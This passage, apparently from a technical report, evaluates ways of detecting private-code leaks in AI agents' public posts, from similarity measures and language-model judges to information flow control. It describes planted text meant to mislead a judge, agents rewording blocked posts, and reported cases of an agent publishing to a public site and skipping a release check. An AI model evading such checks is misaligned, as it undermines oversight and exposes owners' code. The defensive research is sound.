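`p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn))`

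Here x1 is the number of times the first word occurs in the post, w1 is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and b until the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose b is −5, the name of an internal pricing service has a weight of 4, and "discount" has a weight of 1.5. A post that contains each once has a sum of 0.5 and a probability of 62%. Newer classifiers use a language model instead of word counts, but they learn from the same kind of labels.

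A classifier can check a post quickly because it doesn't need to find a matching private file. It can also flag an English description that uses internal names.

The classifier's main weakness is its labels. The same developers often write a company's private and public code in the same style, so a classifier would have little basis for flagging something like the discount rule, which contains only ordinary words. If private files all begin with a confidentiality notice, the classifier may learn to recognise the notice and ignore the code. The company can test for this by removing the notices and trying the classifier on whole repositories left out of the training data.

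Classifiers are also slow to adapt. When a company publishes a private project, it only has to add the project to a fingerprint check's exclusion set, but a classifier may keep flagging the project until the company retrains the classifier. A classifier also gives reviewers only a probability, without a private file to compare the post with. It would be more useful for a narrow job, such as spotting posts about an unreleased product.

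### Measures of structure

Another approach is to compare how two programs are built. CodeBLEU, a score that researchers use to grade AI-written code, is a weighted average of four comparisons:

`CodeBLEU = α·tokens + β·keywords + γ·syntax + δ·data flow`

The first counts short runs of tokens that the two programs share, and the second does the same but gives the language's keywords extra weight. The third counts matching branches in the two programs' syntax trees, and the fourth compares which values each program computes from which others. The four measures' weights add up to 1 and are equal by default.

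Tree edit distance uses only the syntax trees. It finds the cheapest series of edits (inserting, deleting or renaming nodes) that turns one tree into the other. If each edit costs 1, the similarity is:

`similarity = max(1 − edits / nodes in the larger tree, 0)`

If the larger tree has 40 nodes and turning one tree into the other takes 12 edits, the similarity is 0.7. Like resemblance, this score is very low when a short snippet is compared with the long file it came from, so a leak check would have to compare single functions.

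Ebrahim and Joy measured how often each method scored a plagiarised pair of programs higher than an honest pair, which guessing would do 50% of the time. CodeBLEU did so essentially every time when the copier had changed only the layout, but only 70% of the time when the copier had replaced loops and conditions with equivalent ones. Between the same two kinds of change, the accuracy of tree edit distance fell from 98% to 61%.

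Some detectors learn what a copy looks like from labelled pairs of programs, but they have similar trouble with rewriting. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on programs altered with 51 kinds of small edit, such as turning `a < b` into `b > a` or `5` into `(2+3)`. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of copies found with the share of reports that are correct. Before the edits, 25 combinations of detector and test set scored above 90%. After all 51 kinds of edit, 21 of them had lost at least ten percentage points. A language model can make larger changes than these edits, none of which reorganised functions or replaced an algorithm.

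### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training pushes the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare two embeddings, a and b, a program usually calculates their cosine similarity:

`cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)`

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Renaming variables or changing a loop usually barely changes the result.

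But embeddings also give high scores to code that merely deals with the same subject. Ebrahim and Joy tested CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual tokens, and it scored both plagiarised and non-plagiarised pairs above 0.99. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) reports that two pieces of code can have similar embeddings yet behave in opposite ways.

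For a leak check, the second problem matters less than the first. A copy of the discount function with one comparison reversed would give the discount to the wrong customers, but it would still reveal the company's numbers. A harmless function that calculates a different discount is a bigger problem, because its embedding may be just as close to the private function's.

### Running both pieces of code

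A checker can ignore wording by running the private and posted functions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. For a price of 100, four orders and 120 days since the last return, the original discount function returns 88. The Type IV copy, which does the same job with a different structure, also returns 88.

The inputs have to be chosen well. If every test customer had three orders or fewer, the discount function would only ever round the price, and the checker could not tell it apart from any other function that rounds a number. The checker also has to work out which input is which, because an agent that rewrites a function with three inputs can put them in any of six orders.

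*DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a tool that automates such tests for Python and Java. A language model writes a program that generates inputs, and the tool looks for inputs that reach new parts of the code. The tool reports how often the two programs agree and gives examples of inputs on which they differ. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) used the same idea to evaluate similarity measures that need less computation. Those measures mostly struggled with pairs of programs that looked alike but behaved differently, or the reverse.

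### A comparison on memorised code

The most detailed comparison of these methods comes from a study of a different kind of leak, in which a language model reproduces code from its training data. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Imperial College London examined how often a model reproduces what a function does without reproducing its text.

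The researchers used four open-source models and code in five programming languages. They compared two versions of each model, a target trained on the code in question and a reference from before that stage of training. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data and used a small language model to pick out those containing logic that an owner would want to keep confidential, such as pricing formulas and fraud rules. Between 7% and 10% of the functions qualified, and the researchers kept up to 5,000 from each dataset.

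Both versions of the model then received a function's name and inputs, along with a little of the code before it, and wrote the rest. To compare the results with the original, the researchers used a coding agent, Claude Code, in four steps:

1. The agent read the original function and designed ten sets of inputs that together covered its branches. Its instructions told it not to look at the generated versions yet.
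2. It built an environment in which the function could run, with stand-ins for databases and outside services.
3. It ran the original and the generated versions on the same inputs. It recorded everything a caller could observe, including return values, errors, changed data and requests to other services.
4. It calculated the share of inputs on which everything matched:

`similarity = matching inputs / valid inputs`

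The researchers counted two functions as equivalent if the similarity was at least 0.8. They accepted a result only if at least eight inputs worked, reached 80% of the function's lines and produced at least two different outcomes. The agent met these conditions for about 90% of functions in most datasets. On the main set of Python functions, simpler automation could test only 2.2% without supporting code, and 12.8% when a language model wrote that code and had one chance to correct it.

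Meeus and colleagues measured text similarity with BLEU, which scores shared runs of one to four tokens, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a near copy. In the largest model, this test missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that BLEU flagged were not functionally equivalent to the original. Depending on the model and language, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions were equivalent to the original only in the target model's version and shared too little text with it for BLEU to flag.

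One original function calculated sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities. It looped through a table of each city's thresholds and rates. The target model wrote a chain of `if` statements with the same cities, thresholds and rates, and its code gave the same output as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model, which had not seen the function, made up flat rates for four American cities.

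The 92.2% doesn't directly measure what fingerprints would miss, because BLEU scores the whole function, while a fingerprint check can flag one short match. The two commission functions have a BLEU score of only 0.26, but their documentation shares an eleven-word sentence. A checker that indexed every run of ten tokens, including comments, would find it.

The 66.9% isn't a false-alarm rate either. In one case, the original function looked up book ratings with a hard-coded access key. The target model reproduced the request almost word for word but replaced the key with a variable, and the two functions never gave the same result. A company would still want to know that somebody had published the rest of the function, which is a reason to use both kinds of comparison in a leak check.

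The reference models' code also resembled the originals fairly often. It was functionally equivalent for up to 6.3% of functions (in C) and a near copy for up to 4.3% (in Rust). Some of these functions had appeared in earlier training data, so not all of the matches are coincidences. On a set of Python functions with less overlap with earlier data, the reference version of the largest model produced near copies 1.2% of the time, and the target version 1.6%. Even a close match is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that an agent has read a private file.

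### How the cheaper methods scored

The execution test took from about two minutes per function in Python to more than four in Rust, so Meeus and colleagues checked whether a faster method could replace it. They used 4,510 Python functions, of which 89 were equivalent to the original. The table shows the share of those 89 that each kind of method found when it wrongly flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the others.

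| Method | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged | 10% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 15–20% | 26–29% | 57–60% |
| Structure | 3–15% | 27–34% | 57–60% |
| Embeddings | 4–11% | 27–30% | 55–61% |
| Language-model judges | 16–49% | 37–68% | 69–83% |

Structure and embeddings were hardly better than text at the 1% level. Three pairs of functions from the study help explain why. Two of the pairs consist of an original and the target model's rewrite of it. The originals are the commission function and a function that calculates a price from the payment method. The third pair consists of a function that builds a request to Baidu's translation service and the reference model's attempt at the same job.

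| Measure | Commission | Payment | Baidu request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same results when run | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Tree edit distance | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings | 0.96–0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Judges | 0.59–0.80 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.80–0.90 |

The text and structural measures rank the pairs in the wrong order, and the embeddings barely separate them. The judges also gave the Baidu pair a high score, which is understandable because the two functions differ only in details such as the range of a random number. That score would still cause a false alarm.

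The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the equivalent functions at the 1% level. Because there were only 89, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 78%. The result also comes from a single set of Python functions. On the other five datasets, which covered all five languages, the researchers tried only a Llama model as judge. With its best prompt, it found 26% to 41%, compared with 14% to 28% for text similarity.

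### The judge's instructions

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Meeus and colleagues tried three prompts. Sonnet found 37% of the equivalent functions when asked about similarity based on grammatical structure, 60% when asked about meaning, and 68% when asked whether the functions had the same logic and would give the same outputs. The Llama model did best with the prompt about meaning, so a prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

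In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences. The F1 score of the small model GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.345 to 0.832 depending on the prompt. Randomness explains little of this variation, since most of the five models they tested gave the same answer at least 90% of the time when asked repeatedly.

Scores also depended on the type of code. OpenAI's o3-mini scored up to 0.943 on solutions to programming contests, but it scored 0.52 lower on average on functions from open-source Java projects. Zhu and colleagues note that contest code has clearer labels, because any two accepted solutions to the same problem count as a match. Private business code is probably more like the open-source projects. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an organisation would have to test its chosen model and prompt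 on its own code to find out.

Judges may also be weaker when an agent translates code into another programming language. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) cites research in which even advanced language models struggled to recognise equivalent programs in different languages, and embedding models trained for the task did better. Such embedding models had a similar advantage in the paper's own tests. Meeus and colleagues, who compared functions in the same language, got different results.

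### Descriptions in plain English

If an agent writes "Customers with more than three orders get 12% off", there is no code to run and no syntax tree to compare. The remaining ways to check it are language-model judges, embeddings and trained classifiers. Most of the evidence on judges here comes from tests with personal or business information rather than source code.

*AgentLeak* (2026) studied leaks in systems where several agents work together. Of the leaks detected, 82% were paraphrases or other disclosures of meaning. A judge found 92.6% of real leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless passages. The researchers measured these rates on the same 200 hand-labelled passages they had used to choose the judge's threshold, so the rates are probably optimistic.

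A judge in *AgentCIScope* (2026) agreed with human reviewers on 92% of 50 tasks. The study attributes this largely to written privacy rules that specified which information was protected, and to requiring the judge to point to the leaked content. By contrast, a judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found 61 of 62 confidentiality breaches but also reported 95 false ones, so only 39% of its reports were correct. It was often too strict and sometimes reported leaks that had not happened.

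These results suggest telling the judge exactly what to protect. Few companies have a list of what is confidential in their code, and writing one that covers every function would take too long. But a language model could first pick out the functions with sensitive logic, as in the study by Meeus and colleagues, and the developers could then write a sentence about each for the judge to check every post against. For the discount function, the sentence might be "The number of orders, the number of days and the percentage are confidential."

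A judge can also report how much a post gives away. The judge in *Facts Without Rules* (2026) labels each output as an exact disclosure, a paraphrase, a hint at the general category of the information, or no disclosure. A company might block the sentence about 12% off as a paraphrase but allow "Regular customers get a discount".

Translation into another human language is a harder test for embeddings. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied leaks of files that hold instructions for an agent's specialised tasks. When agents reworded the file, its average cosine similarity to the original stayed between 90% and 96%. When they translated it into Chinese, the similarity fell to between 28% and 39%, but a GPT-5.4 judge still estimated that 91% to 96% of the content had leaked. A threshold on cosine similarity could therefore miss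 a nearly complete translation. The test doesn't establish how accurate the judge was, because Wang and colleagues used its estimate as their measure of leakage. They also tried only one embedding model, and others may handle translation better.

### Finding the right private file

In all these comparisons, the researchers already had the pair of code samples. A leak check starts with only the post, so it must first retrieve the private files that the post might have come from. If it doesn't retrieve the right file, the judge can't compare that file with the post.

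Comparing a post with everything in a private corpus would take too long. A corpus of seven million lines might contain about 470,000 functions of 15 lines each. At two minutes per function, running the execution test on all of them one after another would take nearly two years. A language-model judge would be faster, but calling it 470,000 times for every post would still be impractical. Zhu and colleagues recommend using existing clone detectors first to reduce the number of pairs that a language model has to judge.

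Embeddings are better suited to this first step than to the final decision. The organisation would compute an embedding for each private function in advance. If each embedding had 1,024 four-byte numbers, the index would take up about 1.9 gigabytes. The checker should search separately for each paragraph and code block in a post, because one sentence about a discount would have little effect on the embedding of a long comment. For each search, it would find the 20 or so closest private functions and pass them to the judge.

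To match an English description to private code, the checker needs an embedding model that places a description close to the code it describes. Programmers already use such models to search for code. A company could also have a language model summarize each private function and index the summaries, so that the checker compares English with English.

The system's overall detection rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the judge's detection rate. If retrieval finds the right file for 80% of leaks and the judge then detects 68% of those, the system catches 54%. The 80% is an illustration, since the studies of judges don't measure retrieval. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests a system for blocking agents' harmful actions, but mentions embedding-based matching of outgoing text with known sensitive data only as something a production version would add.

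Retrieving more files makes missing the right one less likely, but it also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of pairs and its errors are independent, comparing a harmless post with 20 files produces at least one false alarm 18% of the time. The real figure might be lower, because the study by Meeus and colleagues used difficult pairs, in which both functions always had the same name and inputs.

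Common code can also keep the right file off a list of matches. The same researchers searched the training data for functions that had an embedding similarity of at least 0.9 to a given function but shared little text with it. In Python, an ordinary function had about 14 such neighbours on average, and a function that the model had reproduced in rewritten form had about 83. If a private corpus contained that many similar functions, a list of 20 matches could easily omit the one that the agent had read. This would matter less if the listed functions were also private and revealed the same logic.

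An embedding index is harder to protect than an index of fingerprints, because applying a keyed hash to the embeddings would destroy the closeness that the search depends on. Anyone who stole the index could therefore test guesses about what the private code does without having to guess its exact wording.

### Text written to mislead the judge

An attacker may have influenced the text that a judge reads, as with GitHub's threat detection job. In a planted issue, the attacker could ask the agent to include a sentence such as "The following example comes from the public documentation", or an instruction addressed to the judge. Meeus and colleagues tested their judges on code that nobody had written to deceive the judges, so their detection rates don't apply to such an attack.

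Because the judge also has access to private code, the organisation can limit the damage from misleading text by running the judge without tools or network access and accepting only a score from it. For code, the organisation can also remove comments before passing the post to the judge and leave them to the fingerprint check. It can't do this with an English description, because the text that might mislead the judge is the same text that might leak the secret.

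Running the code gives a verdict that doesn't depend on claims made in the post. But an attacker may have influenced the code, so the checker needs to run it on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable. If a coding agent sets up the test, that agent also reads the code and could follow instructions hidden in it.

An attacker can also make an execution test fail without hiding the secret. If the posted discount function returned "88.00 euros" instead of 88, none of its outputs would match the original's, but anyone who read it would still learn the rule. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that formatting differences and small bugs can conceal a leak this way. A judge can recognise that such a difference is superficial, so a checker shouldn't clear a post just because the execution test found no match.

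## How many false alarms would the check raise?

Most of the check's alarms would probably be false, because harmless posts far outnumber leaks. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 posts, of which 10 leak private code. Suppose also that the check flags 1% of the harmless posts and 68% of the leaks, which was the rate for the best language-model judge that Meeus and colleagues tested. It would raise about 100 false alarms and 7 correct ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

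These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has published the share of agents' posts that leak private code, and the 68% comes from pairs of functions rather than whole posts. If L is the share of posts that leak, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then:

`share of alarms that are real = L·T / (L·T + (1 − L)·F)`

With the same checker, 41% of alarms would be real if one post in 100 were a leak, but only 0.7% would be real if one in 10,000 were. Judging a detector by its accuracy alone, without considering how rare its target is, is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites an extreme case in which only about 0.01% of a large security team's daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

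A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more leaks. The table still uses 10 leaks in 10,000 posts, along with the best result any judge achieved at each false positive rate.

| Harmless posts flagged | Leaks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 6.8 | 100 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 10 | 33% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the alarms in the middle row would take about nine hours to review, or 80 minutes for each leak caught. That may be worthwhile to protect a pricing algorithm. Loosening the threshold to 10% would catch 1.5 more leaks but require about 50 hours of review for each additional leak.

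The workload also depends on the number of posts. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious Python packages for two kinds of user. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a false positive rate of 0.1% meant 2.18 false alarms a day. A company that used only 584 packages could accept a rate of 10%, which meant only 1.24 a day. Similarly, an organisation whose agents post 20 times a day could accept a rate of 5%, or one false alarm a day, but the same rate would produce 500 a day at 10,000 posts.

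### Many comparisons for each post

The 1% in the example applies to a whole post, but the judge's measured error rate applies to a single pair of functions, and a checker would compare each post with several candidate files. If each of n comparisons has an independent chance p of a false match, the share of harmless posts flagged is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With 50 candidates and a 1% chance of a false match for each, the chance of at least one false match is 39%. The checker would then raise about 3,900 false alarms in the example instead of 100.

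The real figure would probably be lower, because the comparisons aren't independent. A post with a common sorting function may match a dozen private files, but the reviewer would still have only one post to check.

If the errors were independent, the organisation would have to lower the false-alarm rate for each pair to about 0.02% to keep the rate for whole posts at 1%. The published test can't show how many leaks a judge would catch at that setting, because 0.02% of its 4,421 non-equivalent pairs is less than one pair.

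Checking flagged posts a second time can also reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a language model, instead of the user, approves or denies the coding agent's actions. A quick filter answers yes or no, and the model reasons at length only about actions that the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions from sessions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%.

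The second stage also let more harmful actions through. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few real cases, the true rate for the 17% figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Auto mode doesn't compare text with private code, so a leak check would have different error rates, but it would have the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

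### Alarm rates in practice

Secret scanners have an easier task than a private-code check, yet they raise many false alarms. GitHub cites a comparison in which 75% of its scanner's findings were real, against 46% for the next best tool. On ten popular repositories, *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false positives from the scanner TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks.

The number of false alarms depends as much on the material scanned as on the tool. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) ran nine scanners on live web applications with 194 known credentials, and one scanner, SecretFinder, raised 1,402 false alarms. Patterns that work well on repositories matched many harmless identifiers in the packaged code that websites send to browsers. According to *SecretSifter* (2026), only 4.3% of SecretFinder's findings were real, and it missed two thirds of the credentials. Titus, a stricter scanner, found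 only a fifth of the credentials, but 78.4% of its findings were real. In a comparison by its own developers, the SecretSifter tool did best when the share of findings that were real and the share of credentials found were combined.

GitHub issues are closer to what agents post. *IssueGuard* (2026) presents a tool that warns people about credentials before they post an issue, and reports an F1 score of 92.7%. But F1 depends on how common real credentials are in the test data, so we can't tell from the score how many of the tool's warnings would be correct in daily use.

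False alarms also tend to come from a few sources. When GitHub scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 apparent credentials. About 18,000 of them were in five repositories, and all of those credentials were inactive, often because they were test data. GitHub closed them in bulk within days, but clearing the whole list took nine months. A few templates or copied libraries might cause most of a leak check's alarms too. If so, excluding them would help more than a stricter threshold. Each exclusion needs a review date, because *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in detection rules.

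GitHub has since added a language model that examines how a suspected credential is used in the surrounding code. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that the model removed 75.76% of a set of customer-confirmed false alarms. Because the set contained only false alarms, this result can't show how many real credentials the model would also dismiss.

DLP software covers a wider range of data, and its results vary just as much. Prophet Security's *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated* (2026) reports that at a British telecoms company, 852 of 8,117 email incidents (about 10%) involved real data loss. The 300 security leaders surveyed by Cyberhaven (2026) estimated, on average, that 51% of alerts were false alarms. MIND's *Alerts and false positives* gives 47%, from a survey of 100. Cyberhaven and MIND both sell DLP products, and managers' estimates are weaker evidence than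 a count of incidents.

The closest data on AI agents come from *ADR* (2026), which describes a system that monitors agents inside a company. Of the sessions it sent to human reviewers, 34% were real incidents, most often exposed credentials. Another 17% were real but not malicious, such as work by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms. The false alarms came largely from sessions with a lot of context, such as when an agent analysed a large codebase. Coding agents do that routinely, so a leak check might have the same problem.

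### How people respond to warnings

An alarm doesn't protect private code if the person who receives it approves the post anyway. In *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (2022), Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues studied a software company whose scanner blocked uploads that seemed to contain credentials. Between June 2019 and May 2020, developers bypassed 51.4% of its warnings.

The researchers then surveyed 113 developers who had recently bypassed the scanner. Half said it had flagged something harmless or a credential that was already in the code. But 36% said the credential was real, including 14% who did not plan to remove it. Some had deadlines, and others thought the risk was low. Removing a credential also took more upload attempts than a one-time bypass, averaging 6.6 compared with 2.6.

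This is one company's experience from several years ago. GitHub (2024) lets organisations see how many bypass requests they receive and how long reviews take, but gives no overall rate.

More recent evidence suggests that people become less careful as warnings add up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

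The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for auto mode. Still, a reviewer of leak alarms would be in a similar position, since in the opening example approving every post would be right 94% of the time. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A leak reviewer may also do better with something substantial to judge, such as the post next to the private passage it matched.

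### Block, redact, hold or return an error

Blocking a post outright is the simplest response and adds no review work. But a false alarm can then discard a bug fix that took the agent hours, or leave a user's question unanswered. The organisation can reduce the loss by saving the blocked post privately so someone can release it later.

Redaction removes the matching part and publishes the rest. This works for a password, because the password is the whole secret, but the rest of a function can still reveal private information. If the checker removes the line `if orders > 3 and days_since_return > 90:` from the discount function, the remaining lines still show that some customers get 12% off, and its input names suggest what the discount depends on. The code would also no longer run, so redacting a proposed change would usually ruin it.

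Replacing private names with placeholders has the same weakness. In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied software-repair agents that can ask an outside language model for advice. A program that inserted placeholders reduced the average number of private names per question to 0.97, from 4.42 in unmodified questions, but the questions still included the surrounding code.

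The researchers also trained an agent to describe private items by their role. On average, its questions contained 1.20 private names and shared 5.9 five-token runs with the private code, compared with 8.4 runs before training. An example of this style is a question about a user's cache key that collides across tenants (separate customers of the same service). The question hides the names but reveals part of the design, which could itself be a leak in a public post. Jiang and colleagues limit their privacy claims to literal text for this reason.

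Holding a flagged post for a person to review preserves the agent's draft and lets the reviewer correct a mistake before publication, but it delays the post. If an agent answers an issue on Friday evening and the reviewer returns on Monday, the user waits all weekend, even if the alarm was false.

The last option is to return an error to the agent and let it try again. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or stops if no user is present.

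For a leak check, retries are much riskier. Suppose the checker catches 68% of leaks and the agent gets three attempts, each worded differently. If the three verdicts are independent, the checker catches all three attempts only 31% of the time (0.68³), so 69% of the leaks get out. Similar wordings would make the verdicts less independent, but every extra attempt is still another opportunity for the checker to miss the leak.

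An agent could reword a blocked comment to get around the check without any ill intent. Agents have tried similar workarounds. Anthropic says that when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, a check before a software release failed, and the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the check.

A detailed error message makes this easier. In an example from Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection*, the message gives the file, the line number, the type of credential and the start of the credential. That helps a developer remove a password, but for private code it would show the agent which lines to reword. It would be safer to tell the agent only that the post is waiting for approval and that it should continue with other work. Anthropic adds an instruction not to work around the block, but gives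 no figure for how often agents follow it.

Holding the post is the best default for a suspected code leak if alarms are rare enough for someone to read them properly.

### What a sound test would need

An organisation can estimate its false positive rate by running the checker on its agents' real posts for a few weeks without blocking anything. Reviewers would check every alarm, and most would be false. If n harmless posts produce no alarms, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 such posts to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%.

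Those posts must include the kinds of shared code that cause innocent matches, such as copied libraries and private mirrors of public projects. Invented examples can give misleading results. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) reports that three secret scanners' ranking by false positives on 292,527 lines of real code was the reverse of their ranking on synthetic data.

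Real leaks are too rare for the organisation to measure the true positive rate from them, so it has to plant some. It should put copied code, rewritten code and English descriptions into otherwise ordinary posts and report the true positive rate for each separately. With 100 planted leaks of each form, a measured rate of 68% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points.

The planted leaks also need variety. One of Mishra's scanners detected nearly every credential in ten different contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. A leak test should therefore place private code in sentences and diffs as well as in code blocks. It should also use many different functions. Mishra counted ten types of credential as ten observations, regardless of how many examples each had, because a scanner handles all examples of a type in much the same way. Similarly, testing one rewrite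 each of fifty functions would reveal more than testing fifty rewrites of one function.

Records of past alerts don't reliably show which ones were false. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* warns that a developer may dismiss a correct alert because the credential has been replaced or the risk seems acceptable. GitHub's team tried to cut false alarms as much as possible while keeping missed real credentials within a fixed limit. It cut false alarms by 95% on its test data but didn't state the limit.

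The results should show how many leaks the checker catches at a false positive rate the organisation can tolerate. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of attack detection, reports the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day, and sets thresholds on data kept separate from the test set. A single score averaged over all thresholds does not show how many leaks are caught at a particular false positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that one such score, ROC AUC, stays the same however rare attacks are, while the share of alarms that are correct can vary more than tenfold. The results of a leak test should therefore include the assumed leak rate. The test should cover the complete system, including retrieval and any retries.

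Finally, the test should record how much useful work the agents still publish. Jiang and colleagues found that agents given a privacy instruction asked for advice less often, but each question was no less revealing. An organisation that counted only the total number of leaks could therefore think its agents had become more careful when they were only posting less.

No published benchmark appears to combine these elements. The closest is the work by Jiang and colleagues, which measures private code in text that agents write during real repairs. But those texts are questions to another model, and the study measures overlap instead of testing whether a checker can separate leaks from harmless posts. One obstacle to building a public benchmark is that companies can't release the private code it would need. Jiang and colleagues used open-source projects as stand-ins. If a benchmark for leak checks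 did the same, the models may have learned the supposedly private code in training and could reproduce it without reading the repository.

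## Would tracking what the agent has read work better?

Tracking what an agent has read can stop reworded leaks that a text comparison would miss, but it also stops many harmless posts. Researchers call this method information flow control. Private data carries a secrecy label that records its source, and an agent that reads the data acquires the label. Software outside the model then blocks any labelled agent from posting publicly, whatever the post contains.

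### The read and write rules

GitHub has been building this into Agentic Workflows. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a label is a set of tags, such as `repo:myorg/web-app` for data from one private repository. Public data has no secrecy tags. If S stands for the set of tags, there are two rules:

`read allowed if S(resource) ⊆ S(agent)`

`write allowed if S(agent) ⊆ S(resource)`

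The symbol ⊆ means every tag in the first set is also in the second. An agent can therefore read a private file only if it already has the file's tag, and it can write only to places that have all of the agent's tags. A small program called a reference monitor makes these comparisons at each tool call. A separate program for each data source assigns the tags, which the monitor treats as meaningless strings.

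In other designs, the agent starts without tags and picks them up as it reads:

`after a read, S(agent) = S(agent) ∪ S(resource)`

Suppose a customer opens an issue in a company's public repository, asking why they were charged full price for an order. The agent that answers can also read the private repository containing the discount function, whose tag is P.

| Step | Agent's tags | Resource's tags | Result |
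|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | None | None | Allowed |
| Read the private discount function | None | P | Allowed, and the agent now has P |
| Comment on the public issue | P | None | Refused |
| Comment in the private repository | P | P | Allowed |

The monitor compares only the tags, so it would refuse the comment whether it contained the function itself, a translation into Go, or the sentence "Customers with more than three orders get 12% off". Paraphrasing therefore doesn't help an attacker. Spreading the rule over several comments doesn't help either, as long as the agent keeps its tag. But the monitor would also refuse a harmless reply such as "Thanks, we're looking into it".

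Microsoft's researchers often write labels as lists of permitted readers instead. If Alice and Bob can read one repository, and Bob and Carol can read another, only Bob may read text derived from both. Removing a reader from the list has the same effect as adding a tag.

### Trusted and untrusted sources

Many systems also give data an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source. FIDES, the Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks both kinds of label. Trusted public data has the fewest restrictions and untrusted secret data has the most. When an agent combines two sources, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind.

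Once an agent has read a stranger's issue and a private file, its context is both untrusted and private. The policy in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* prevents such an agent from posting publicly. Microsoft points out that this would stop an attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated, while an agent that used only public repositories, or only private ones, could finish its task without asking anyone.

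The policy could be stricter. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rules. The confidentiality rule lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The integrity rule allows an action only if everything that influenced it came from a trusted source. A system that allows any action satisfying either rule will let an agent publish private data as long as no untrusted text has influenced the decision.

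Requiring only one of the two rules to hold reduces interruptions, but it protects only against attackers. If a maintainer asks an agent to report a bug in private code to a public project, every source the agent reads may be trusted, and it can still paste in too much of the code. The agents in the PixelLeak cases were following their own developers' requests. To prevent such accidents, an organisation needs to enforce the confidentiality rule on its own.

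### Microsoft's prototypes

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. Files and issues from public repositories are labeled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories are labeled private and trusted. An experimental mode of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, keeps one label for the agent's whole context and updates it after every tool result. It checks the label before certain GitHub actions, but it does not yet cover all tools or any other company's servers.

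Extending the labels to more servers takes work. Microsoft released a gateway that can add them to an existing server. But for each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to outputs, and choose a policy.

Coding agents also do much of their work in a shell, where one command can open hundreds of files. A label based only on the text the model has seen would miss private data that a command reads and sends elsewhere without displaying it. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh, a shell that tracks such data:

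1. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and starts with the label of the agent's context.
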